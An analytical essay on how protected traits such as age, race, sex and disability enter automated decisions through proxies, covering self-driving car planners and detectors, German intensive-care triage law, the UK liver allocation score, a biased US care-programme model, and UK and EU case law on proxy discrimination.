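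The algorithm matters because ordinary training minimises total error, which gives a large group more influence than a small one. In the data that Wilson and colleagues used, lighter-skinned pedestrians outnumbered darker-skinned ones by about 3.5 to 1. When they retrained a detector with errors on darker-skinned people counting three times as much, its strict-overlap score for that group rose from 53.5% to 58.3%. The score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8% to 63.4%, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. More suitable training data can also help. Further training on pedestrian images cut one YOLOv12 model's leg-position gap from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a strict confidence threshold.

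Hölzer counts unequal treatment as discrimination only when it is wrongful, and negligence about a foreseeable risk can make it wrongful. After seven years of published measurements, a manufacturer could hardly argue that no one could have foreseen a higher miss rate for children.

### How an injury estimate lets age in

Every manufacturer wants to prevent its software from missing pedestrians. Age can also affect the software's decision through an accurate estimate.

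Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that a car, unlike a vehicle on rails, can predict several ways of crashing and select the one with the least damage. Later planners put a number on the damage by defining risk as

probability of a collision × expected harm.

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) proposes making this calculation on board in real time. In its main scenario, a car with two occupants must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians, and it could steer towards whichever collision would cause less severe injuries. Planners still usually minimise risk, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026). That paper introduces a planner that can switch between road users' perspectives when it selects whose risk to minimise.

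Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published the most detailed of these designs. Their planner generates many possible paths, calculates the risk to every road user on each, sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk if it has an alternative, and takes the path with the lowest cost. To estimate the harm to a person A in a collision with B, it first works out how abruptly A's speed would change:

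Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle at which the two collide. A second formula converts the result into a harm value between 0 and 1, tied to the probability of a serious injury:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The constants come from American crash records. They depend on whether the person is protected by a vehicle's shell and on the point of impact. The researchers left out age, gender and quality of life, partly to comply with the law and the advice of ethics committees.

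The formula still includes mass, though, and body mass correlates with age. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing pedestrian at 50 km/h, the speed of a 75 kg adult changes by 47.6 km/h and that of a 25 kg child by 49.2 km/h. A planner that estimated each pedestrian's mass would therefore expect slightly more harm to the child. A developer can remove this difference by assigning the same mass to every pedestrian.

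The planner chooses a path by combining several principles. One minimises the average risk, another the differences in risk between people, and a third the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable. The planner also gives less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues tested it without this adjustment in 2,000 simulated scenarios, against a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner kept the car's own risk about as low as the selfish one did, and exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk. Few accidents occurred, and the total harm they caused to other road users was similar under both planners. The test compared risks by type of road user, not by pedestrians' age.

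Leaving age out makes the harm estimate less accurate for frail people, so a developer who wants the most accurate estimate has a reason to put age back in. The invented figures below illustrate what would happen then.

| | Path towards the twenty-year-old | Path towards the eighty-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of death in a collision | 10% | 30% |
| Expected deaths | 0.02 | 0.06 |

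The planner steers towards the younger person, even though no one has given the old person's life a higher weight. It would do so even if that path carried a 50% chance of a collision, because 0.5 × 10% is 0.05, which is still less than 0.06. The other principles lead to the same choice. The gap in risk between the two people is 0.02 on the path towards the younger person and 0.06 on the other, and the greatest possible harm is 10% on the first path and 30% on the second. If the planner used the same chance of death for both people, every principle would produce a tie.

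This can happen even if the planner has no age estimate. Suppose half of the pedestrians are old and half young, 40% of the old and 1% of the young use a walking frame, and only age affects the chance of dying in a collision. A model trained on injury records that mention walking frames but not ages would predict death in 29.5% of collisions for pedestrians with a frame, almost exactly the figure for old people, and in 17.5% for pedestrians without one. With a collision chance of 0.2 on each path, that gives 0.059 and 0.035 expected deaths, so the car steers away from the person with the frame. Height could separate children from adults in the same way, and gait could separate many old adults from young ones. Developers cannot simply delete these features, because the software needs a pedestrian's walking speed to predict where they will be.

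A trait can also affect the estimated probability of a collision through the way a person moves. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues represents each road user's future position as a probability distribution around the most likely path. A child who may dart off in any direction should have a wider distribution than an adult who walks steadily, so the risks on each path will differ even if the harm values are equal. Li and Okhrin's tests could not have revealed errors in such predictions because their simulator used pedestrians' recorded paths with random noise added.

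The case for including frailty is that it saves lives. In the invented example, tossing a coin between the paths would cause 0.04 expected deaths, twice as many as steering towards the younger person. The case against is that the young would bear the whole risk in every such dilemma because of their age, which is what the ban was meant to prevent. The engineer's choice of whether to count deaths or lost years of life also affects which age group the car protects. If the younger person had sixty years left and the older person nine, steering towards the younger would cost 1.2 expected years of life and steering towards the older 0.54, so a planner that counted years would steer towards the older person.

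This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody has yet observed it in a car. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues has no frailty term, and neither does the agent by Li and Okhrin, which uses the same harm formula.

### Preferences learned from rewards, raters and drivers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Li and Okhrin trained their agent this way on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. It earned 25 points for reaching its destination and lost 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A separate constraint limited the risk it could create for all road users. On 75 new scenarios, the average risk to others was 0.071 under the strictest limit, compared with 0.398 for a version that ignored this risk.

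In one scenario, the car came up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic. The agent stayed back, while versions without parts of its design tried to overtake. Its code had no rule for waiting behind cyclists, and the risk constraint gave them no special priority. The behaviour probably arose because a collision does more harm to a light, slow road user than to a car. This learned rule is welcome, and the agent is unlikely to learn one about age because it receives only four numbers about each person. However, a model that learned from camera images could acquire rules about any visible kind of person whose presence affected the reward.

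The reward can also come from human judgments. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a model to take over when braking can no longer prevent a collision and to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Human raters compared pairs of manoeuvres and marked the more ethical one. A reward model then learned to score manoeuvres so that

probability that raters prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B),

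where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The driving model trained mostly on these scores.

This method can make a preference stronger. Suppose that raters prefer sparing a child to sparing an adult in 80% of otherwise equal pairs. The formula gives the manoeuvre that spares the child a score 1.39 points higher. The finished driving model always takes the action it scores highest, so if it has learned the scores well, it spares the child every time. A 55% majority would produce a lead of only 0.2 points, but the model would still spare the child every time if the manoeuvres were otherwise equal. Raters who tend to favour sparing the young, as Moral Machine respondents did, could therefore produce a fixed rule without stating one.

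The experiment concerned a different preference. The researchers wanted the model to minimise casualties and wrote rules that determined the correct action in each of 200 scenarios. With human feedback, the model chose correctly in 42.5% of the test scenarios, compared with a peak of 90.3% without it. In about half of the scenarios, the model sacrificed the car's occupants instead of minimising casualties, which the researchers attribute to raters who rewarded self-sacrifice or inaction.

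That explanation is plausible but uncertain. There were only two raters. The model never swerved left, although this was the correct action in half of all scenarios, and a preference for self-sacrifice does not explain why it would swerve right but never left. Some of the result may be a training failure. To rule that out, Mbrice and colleagues point to a second model that reliably learned to stay on course, but this was the correct action in every one of its scenarios, so it could succeed while ignoring its inputs. They report no test of whether raters' preferences about age or sex carried over to the model.

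Driving software could also learn to favour some people by imitating human drivers. Yoldas and colleagues cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross. An end-to-end model trained on recordings of such drivers scores better the more closely it matches what they did, so it could reproduce the difference if pedestrians' race helped to predict when the drivers stopped.

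Yoldas and colleagues did not test a model of that kind, but they found that general-purpose models change their driving advice with the pedestrian's traits. The researchers described 3,157 scenes in which someone was about to cross, added a trait, and asked language models whether the car should stop. The small model Qwen-3 recommended stopping for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not mentioned, 61% of those described as female, and 10% of those described as paralysed. The model may have inferred that a paralysed person could not step into the road, but its advice could still endanger a wheelchair user waiting at the kerb. Other models varied much less. Llama-3.1 recommended stopping for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% in every other disability category. GPT-4o, by far the largest model tested, nearly always recommended stopping, and some of its statistically significant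 differences were as small as half a percentage point.

Vision-language models shown photographs had to infer the traits themselves. Qwen-2.5-VL recommended stopping for 7% of the pedestrians it classified as having fair skin and for none of those it classified as having the darkest skin. Qwen-3-VL recommended stopping for 35% of those it classified as women and 28% of those it classified as men. These differences are harder to interpret because the photographs also differed in other ways. Either way, models that so rarely recommend stopping for someone about to cross are unfit to drive. All the tests used still images or text, and none involved a car.

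A trait can end up in a description even when the developer tries to keep it out. To produce the written scenes, the researchers asked Qwen-3-VL to describe 3,346 images and told it to refer to pedestrians only as "pedestrians". It still mentioned the person's gender in 258 descriptions, and the researchers had to delete it by hand. In a system that passes such descriptions to a language model for a driving decision, nobody would be there to delete those mentions.

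### Whether a car can perceive such traits

Hölzer's objection, that current systems cannot reliably recognise age or gender, bears on all of this except the missed pedestrians.

The labelling work behind the detector studies gives some evidence of how much an image reveals. Two annotators for Li and colleagues independently marked pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall as children or adults. Their agreement ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and from 0.80 to 0.87 for gender. People can therefore read these traits from ordinary street images, and a neural network could learn to do the same. Skin tone was harder to label. Wilson and colleagues found that even a single annotator labelled small images inconsistently, and they kept only pedestrians whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, such as 200 by 50. The objection is therefore strongest for distant pedestrians, but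 the people at risk in a dilemma are usually close to the car and fill much more of the image.

Suppose a car's software correctly identifies the younger of two people only 60% of the time, and the car always steers based on the result. One age group will then bear the risk in 60% of dilemmas. The effect would be hard to notice in any single accident, but it would add up across a large fleet.

The objection is reasonable when applied to the example of the twenty-year-old and the eighty-year-old. The annotators separated children from adults, which is easier than judging the age of an adult. None of these experiments examined whether a driving model encodes the difference between young and old adults, or whether it uses that difference to steer.

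Asking a model which traits it can perceive will not show whether those traits affect its advice about when to stop. GPT-4o refused to answer questions about the gender or ethnicity of people in photographs, so Yoldas and colleagues had to leave it out of their image tests. Those traits could still affect its advice.

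## Triage, organ allocation and care programmes in hospitals

When a car uses injury estimates to choose its path, age can affect the choice, and German and EU vehicle law does not settle whether this is allowed. Hospitals face the same problem when they run short of beds, organs or nurses, because they usually give scarce care to the patients they expect to benefit most, and expected benefit varies with age and disability. In German intensive care, these traits can influence decisions through a doctor's forecast of survival. In British liver transplantation, age is an explicit input to a formula. In an American care programme, race influenced decisions through the quantity that the model was trained to predict.

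### German triage law from 2021 to 2026

Triage means choosing whom to treat when a hospital cannot treat everyone. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Germany had no statute on who should get the last intensive care bed, only recommendations from medical societies. People with severe disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this left them unprotected. In December 2021 the court agreed, citing article 3(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. It ordered the legislature to act without delay.

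The court did not object to choosing by prognosis. According to the *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, a 2026 paper by an alliance of disability organisations, the ruling allows doctors to choose by patients' current and short-term chance of surviving the acute illness with intensive care. Other illnesses may count only if they directly affect that chance. The court also saw a danger that doctors would group disabilities with other illnesses or assume that disabled people recover badly.

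Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises its main provisions:

- doctors could allocate intensive care only by current and short-term probability of survival;
- they were not to consider disability, age or degree of frailty;
- they could not take treatment away from one patient to give it to another;
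- two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree.

The section applied only when a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage.

Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in an order of 23 September 2025, published that November. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, declares the section void because it is incompatible with article 12(1) of the Basic Law, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation. A law may restrict how doctors work only if the right legislature passes it, and the court held that triage is a matter for the sixteen federal states. According to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, the court reasoned that the section dealt with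 the consequences of a pandemic and did nothing to fight one. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether a ban on using age, disability or frailty is acceptable in substance.

The 2021 order therefore still stands, but the statute implementing it is treated as if it had never existed. Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025) mocks this outcome, in which the court found that "the legislature" had failed in its duty and, four years later, that the same body was not the legislature responsible. Section 5c no longer binds doctors, according to the law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025). The Ärztekammer Bremen welcomed the decision on behalf of the state's doctors in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*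 (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules at once.

That has not happened quickly. The Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026) records that the state health ministers resolved in June 2026, without opposing votes, that a statute is needed. They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it or whether it has to be federal after all, and asked for draft wording. They promised protection for people with disabilities and legal certainty for doctors, but did not mention age. Article 3(3) does not list age either, so a new statute could satisfy the resolution and still drop section 5c's ban on using age. The Deutscher Behindertenrat wants the law to name older people who need care as a protected group.

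### Whether a medical criterion can be a proxy

Survival in intensive care falls with age because the lungs, heart and kidneys lose spare capacity and chronic illnesses accumulate. The link with disability varies by condition. A muscle disease that weakens breathing lowers the chance of surviving pneumonia, while deafness does not.

Defenders of survival-based triage argue that survival is a medically relevant criterion, not a proxy, so age plays no part in the decision even if the result favours the young. Under the test by Prince and Schwarcz, this is a good defence of survival itself, which is useful to the doctor whether or not it tracks age. But nobody can observe a patient's probability of survival, so a doctor or a model has to estimate it and may use age to do so.

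Suppose that a fifty-year-old and an eighty-year-old with the same pneumonia need the last bed. Patients with good lung reserve survive in 80% of cases and patients with poor reserve in 40%, whatever their age. Three quarters of the fifty-year-olds have good reserve, but only a quarter of the eighty-year-olds. A model that knows a patient's age but not their reserve will predict survival of 70% for every fifty-year-old (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%) and 50% for every eighty-year-old. Over many such pairs, three ways of choosing give these results:

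| Method | Younger patient gets the bed | Chosen patient survives |
|---|---|---|
| toss a coin | 50% | 60% |
| estimate survival from age | 100% | 70% |
| measure lung reserve, toss a coin if equal | 75% | 72.5% |

Estimating survival from age and measuring lung reserve both count as choosing by survival probability, but they lead to very different results for an eighty-year-old with strong lungs. She never gets the bed under the estimate, while under the measurement she gets it whenever the younger patient's lungs are weak, and half the time when both have good reserve. The argument from medical relevance therefore supports only the measurement, and a hospital would have to say which of the two it uses. A *paired-scenario test* checks this by changing the patient's age, keeping lung reserve fixed, and seeing whether the ranking changes. A blind model could fail a similar test if it used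 the length of a patient's prescription list in place of age.

When doctors measure reserve, the younger patient still gets the bed three times out of four. Under indirect discrimination law, a decision-maker would have to justify that kind of gap, and the justification here is strong because more patients survive than under a coin toss. The situation is more difficult when nobody has measured the lungs, because a ban on considering age then lowers survival in the example from 70% to 60%. Section 5c appears to have allowed those additional deaths, although its requirement of two independent examinations would have reduced their number by making doctors assess each patient individually.

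Disability adds a problem that better measurement of the patient may not solve. A survival model learns from what happened to earlier patients. If doctors gave up sooner on people with learning disabilities, those patients would have died more often, and the model would learn that the disability itself predicts death. Its forecasts could then look accurate on the old records while leading doctors to keep giving up sooner on these patients.

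The Deutscher Behindertenrat goes further than the repealed statute did. If several patients each have a real prospect of surviving treatment, it wants doctors not to compare their chances, because it believes ranking invites discrimination. In the example, even the weakest patients have a 40% chance, so all patients would have an equal claim to treatment. The paper does not say how doctors should then choose, and a coin toss would save fewer people than measuring reserve.

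The organisation also rejects standardised frailty scales and asks for an individual judgment, with the facts and assumptions behind each decision in writing. That demand would be hard for software to meet, because a statistical model always assigns a patient the average outcome of people with similar recorded traits, which is what the organisation objects to in a frailty scale.

### The British liver score

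The United Kingdom allocates many donor livers by formula. Until 2018, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national list. It ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which combines two statistical models built from registry data. One predicts survival on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. In outline,

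benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without it,

with both terms counted over the next five years only.

The formula uses 21 facts about the patient, including age, and seven about the donor, according to the campaigning and information site agediscrimination.info. Because it uses age openly, it would breach a ban on age as an input, and nobody would have to detect a hidden proxy to show this. It may still be lawful, because Britain's Equality Act 2010 permits different treatment by age if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, and saving lives is clearly a legitimate aim.

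Age can push the score either way. Older patients tend to die sooner without a transplant, which raises their benefit, and tend to live less long after one, which lowers it. The five-year limit matters too, because it ignores most of what a young person stands to gain. These invented patients illustrate the effect:

| Expected years of life | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without a transplant | 3.5 | 2.0 |
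| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| **Benefit over five years** | **1.2** | **2.2** |
| Whole life, without a transplant | 5 | 2.5 |
| Whole life, with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| **Benefit over a lifetime** | **25** | **9.5** |

The older patient comes first over five years or when ranked by need alone, while the younger comes first over a lifetime or when ranked by survival after the operation. Allen and colleagues compared such goals by simulating who would have received livers under the waiting-list model, the post-transplant model and the combined score, using real registrations that had not been used to build the models. Choosing among the goals is an ethical decision, and in the invented case it also decides which age group gets the liver. The choice had the same effect for the car planner that could count either deaths or lost years of life.

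Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that, after the change, donor livers moved from younger to older patients, death rates became equal across the age range, and short-term mortality on the waiting list fell. Whether this is discrimination against the young depends on which outcome is compared. An auditor testing for age bias would fail the score on access to livers, which fell for younger patients, but pass it on death rates, which no longer differed by age.

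Agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients had longer waits even before the scheme and that the difference has since widened. A longer average wait does not prove that the formula penalises youth, because younger patients may on average be less ill. It is better to compare two patients with the same test results and different ages. This is easy with an explicit formula, because one can enter the same patient twice, changing only the age, and compare the scores. Doing the same for a car's learned policy would require a simulator and many runs.

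An explicit formula can still be hard for patients and doctors to follow. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised some of the score's results and argued that the people affected should be able to understand the basis of a decision.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, has worked on new estimates for the survival models, using 8,393 adult registrations from 2006 to 2016 that it extracted from the registry in June 2020. It analysed patients with and without cancer separately, and examined whether tumour size, the number of tumours and a blood marker for liver cancer affected survival. This work began before the criticism about age appeared. New estimates can correct how much each factor counts, including age, but neither new estimates nor removing age from the formula would lengthen the five-year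 window.

### When the proxy is the thing predicted

In the United States, hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, a commercial model scores everyone and the programme takes those with the highest scores. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on data that outsiders rarely get: one such model's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict, and the patients' later health.

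The model was given a year of insurance claims data for each patient, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the following year. Patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their own doctors to be considered for it.

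Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients who had the same score, using data from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts could be misleading because people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. By these measures too, Black patients were sicker at the same score, with worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney function and anaemia.

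The model's cost predictions, however, showed little racial bias. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predictions with recorded outcomes, a standard check for bias, would have found little wrong.

Cost is a poor measure of need, and it understates the needs of Black patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty can still keep insured people from getting care when they lack transport, time off work or childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination by doctors and distrust of them, and cite a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors. Whatever the causes,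 the hospital had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a model that predicted spending correctly would rank the Black patients as healthier.

The proxy in this case is in the target, the quantity that the model is trained to predict, so none of the usual remedies for inputs can remove it. Withholding race had already failed. If the developers had also altered the claims data until the score carried no information about race, Black patients would have made up 11.9% of the top group, the same as their share of the whole sample. They made up 17.7% under the actual, biased model, so the change would have given them fewer places even though they were the sicker group.

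A test that switches a patient's race would also have missed the problem. Race is not an input, so two patients with identical claims get identical scores. But two patients with identical illnesses may have different claims if one has seen specialists and had an operation while the other has gone to the emergency room. The result of such a test depends on whether the examiner holds the claims or the illnesses fixed.

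To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients nearest the cut-off on either side were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which a forecasting model does not have, but the 46.5% figure is often quoted as if a corrected model had achieved it.

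A second experiment shows more clearly what a usable model could achieve. The researchers trained three new models without race, changing only the target, and tested them on patients held back from training. The results below are for the 3% of patients with each model's highest scores.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
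|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. That group accounted for more of the illness but less of the total cost, a drawback for a programme meant partly to save money. For a plaintiff in a disparate impact case, the illness model comes close to being the less discriminatory alternative. The facts fit a claim of direct discrimination much less well. The developers seem to have chosen cost because insurers record it carefully and the whole industry used it, and it would have been just as convenient if it had no connection with race.

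Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected only a little of the distortion. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health, regardless of the cost score, would have given 29.2%. A hospital that relies on human reviewers to catch a biased score should expect them to mostly follow the score.

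The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same thing. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training method but tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

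This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it has limits. Health has no single correct measure, and a count of chronic conditions gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure. Replacing the target lets people argue openly about what to measure, as British doctors and patients are doing over a five-year window. Checking the new target also requires records of each patient's race, which this hospital had.

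### The US rule on decision support tools

Since the study appeared, the US Department of Health and Human Services has issued a rule on such models, *45 C.F.R. § 92.210*, under the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act (section 1557). Paragraph (a) forbids covered organisations to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of patient care decision support tools. Paragraph (b) requires them to make continuing "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with input variables that measure any of those traits. Paragraph (c) requires them to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

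The duties fall on the tools' users, and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a law firm's guide, gives hospitals, health care providers and health insurers as examples. The definition of a tool includes paper checklists as well as software. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, by another law firm, explains that it covers tools for assessing health, recommending care and determining eligibility, but not those for scheduling, staffing, supplies or medical coding. A score used to decide who enters a care programme should therefore count, at least where it supports a clinical decision.

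The text neither defines reasonable efforts nor gives a test for them, and an effort can be reasonable without succeeding. PlainStamp's *HHS Section 1557 (Patient Care Decision Support Tools)*, an online compliance guide, says the duties to identify and mitigate applied from 1 May 2025. It reports that the department's civil rights office expects more of larger and richer organisations, and more when a tool is riskier, and it advises users to document what they did. On that approach, a hospital group with its own analysts could hardly refuse to check whether patients of different races with the same score are equally healthy, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. A small clinic might satisfy the rule by asking the vendor for such a comparison.

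Both duties were still in force on 8 February 2026, according to a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) checked for updates that day.

Under paragraph (b), hospitals look for discrimination in a tool's inputs. A hospital that searched the care-programme model for a variable measuring race would have found none, but it would still have had to list the model because age and sex were inputs. Paragraph (c) then refers to the risk of discrimination from the tool's use, without limiting it to the traits that put the tool on the list. On that reading, the hospital should have examined race as well. Paragraph (c) would not apply to a similar model without age, sex or anything that measures disability among its inputs. The hospital would still be subject to the general ban in paragraph (a), but it would have no specific duty to look for a cost target that ranks sick patients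 as healthy.

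## When courts treat a proxy as the trait itself

Hospitals covered by the US rule on decision support tools must look for inputs that measure a protected trait, but the rule does not settle how closely an input must track the trait to count. British and European courts have worked on that question for decades, in cases about criteria much simpler than a machine-learning model. When a court treats a proxy as the trait itself, using the proxy is direct discrimination, and the decision-maker generally cannot defend it with a good reason. Otherwise the claim is at most one of indirect discrimination, which the decision-maker can defeat with a good enough reason.

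### Free swimming at pensionable age

*James v Eastleigh Borough Council* reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in 1990. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and their council let people of pensionable age use its swimming pool for free. Women reached pensionable age at 60 and men at 65, so Mrs James swam free while her husband had to pay. The council's rule did not mention sex. The Court of Appeal had ruled for the council because it looked at the council's subjective reason for the rule, and the council had not set out to favour women.

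The House of Lords disagreed. Under its test, a man suffers direct discrimination if he would have been treated better but for his sex, whatever the motive. Mr James won because a woman of 61 could swim free. *Result Decides Discrimination not Motive*, a case note, quotes Lord Bridge's explanation that "pensionable age" was "no more than a convenient shorthand expression" for 60 in a woman and 65 in a man. A council that wrote out both ages would obviously be discriminating by sex, and it still discriminates if it uses a shorter name for the same rule.

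In general, pensionable age is a poor guide to sex. Suppose a town has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, spread evenly over the ages from 20 to 79. About 333 women and 250 men swim free, so guessing that every free swimmer is a woman would be right only 57% of the time. Among people aged 60 to 64, however, free entry identifies sex perfectly. A reviewer who measured proxy capacity across the whole town would probably pass the rule.

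The "but for" test suits an opaque model in one respect, because nobody has to find a motive in it. But the examiner has to decide which other facts change along with the trait. If Mr James's sex changes and his pension status stays the same, he still pays, and the council passes the test. The council fails only if his pension status changes too. The law links pension status to sex, but with a learned policy the examiner would have to work out which of a person's features would differ if the trait did.

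British courts have since limited the idea to criteria that correspond exactly to a trait. Everyone who loses out must have the trait, though not everyone with the trait has to lose out. In the James case, among people of the same age, everyone who lost out was a man.

### Criteria that EU law treats as inseparable from a trait

The Court of Justice of the European Union treats some criteria as "inextricably linked" to a trait. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, trace this idea through the court's judgments. Rejecting a job applicant for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. In a country where same-sex couples cannot marry, a credit score that rewards marriage discriminates directly by sexual orientation.

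The 2021 WABE judgment goes further than the British test. The court held that an employer who bans all visible religious, political and philosophical signs does not directly discriminate by religion, since anyone may have a religion or belief. It also held that banning only large, conspicuous signs may be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. Yet that ban also affects an employee who wears a large political badge, so not everyone it disadvantages has the trait.

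The court had dealt with a geographical proxy in *Nikolova vs CEZ Electricity*, a 2015 judgment usually known as CHEZ. In mainly Roma districts, a Bulgarian electricity company hung its customers' meters on pylons six to seven metres up, too high for almost anyone to read, while elsewhere it put them below two metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in one of the districts, complained, although she was not Roma.

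The court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered from the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. Nor did the district's mixed population rule out direct discrimination. The practice would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. The Court of Justice left that finding to the Bulgarian court, but the judgment lists evidence that could support it:

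- the company used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma;
- it had asserted in other cases that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering;
- it offered no proof of the tampering and called it common knowledge;
- it had treated every resident as a suspect for almost a quarter of a century.

Once such facts raise a presumption of discrimination, the company has to prove that it acted only for objective reasons unrelated to ethnic origin. National courts must also make sure that a company's refusal to disclose information does not defeat the law's purpose. The Bulgarian court never had to decide the case because the company agreed to lower the meters, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

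These rules of proof may do more than any definition of a proxy to help people challenge an opaque model. A claimant who cannot see inside a lender's model could point to refusals concentrated in Roma districts and to the lender's silence about how the model works. The lender would then have to explain the pattern, and could hardly do so by saying that the model is too complex to explain. It is less clear whose reasons a court should examine. A lender that chose a model for its accuracy did not introduce it for reasons relating to ethnic origin, even if the model infers ethnic origin and uses it. The word "maintained" helps claimants to some extent, because a lender that keeps the model after discovering the inference has made a choice about the inference.

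A Danish housing case brought the court closer to statistical criteria. Denmark requires some deprived areas to reduce their public family housing if "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents for five years. Tenants in those areas may lose their homes. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025), the CJEU repeated that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, which depends on a set of factors such as language, religion and background. But it added that a broad category covering many ethnic origins can still be inseparable from ethnic origin, and that documents from the drafting of the law can help show this. The court's adviser, Advocate General Ćapeta, had found direct discrimination. EU Law Analysis (2026) notes that the judges did not fully adopt her opinion. They left the decision to the Danish court.

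A model that combines birthplace, surname and language comes closer to the concept of ethnic origin in this ruling than any one of those features does. The court also accepted that an increased risk of losing one's home can be less favourable treatment. If courts applied that reasoning to harm allocation, a policy that shifted danger onto one group could be discriminatory before anyone was hurt.

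### Proof without an explanation

Claimants who cannot show that a criterion is a proxy for a trait can still rely on its effects. The UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) made this easier. The Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before promotion to certain grades. Consultants found that black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and that candidates aged 35 or older passed at 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. Each gap had a 0.1% likelihood of arising by chance, but nobody knew what caused it.

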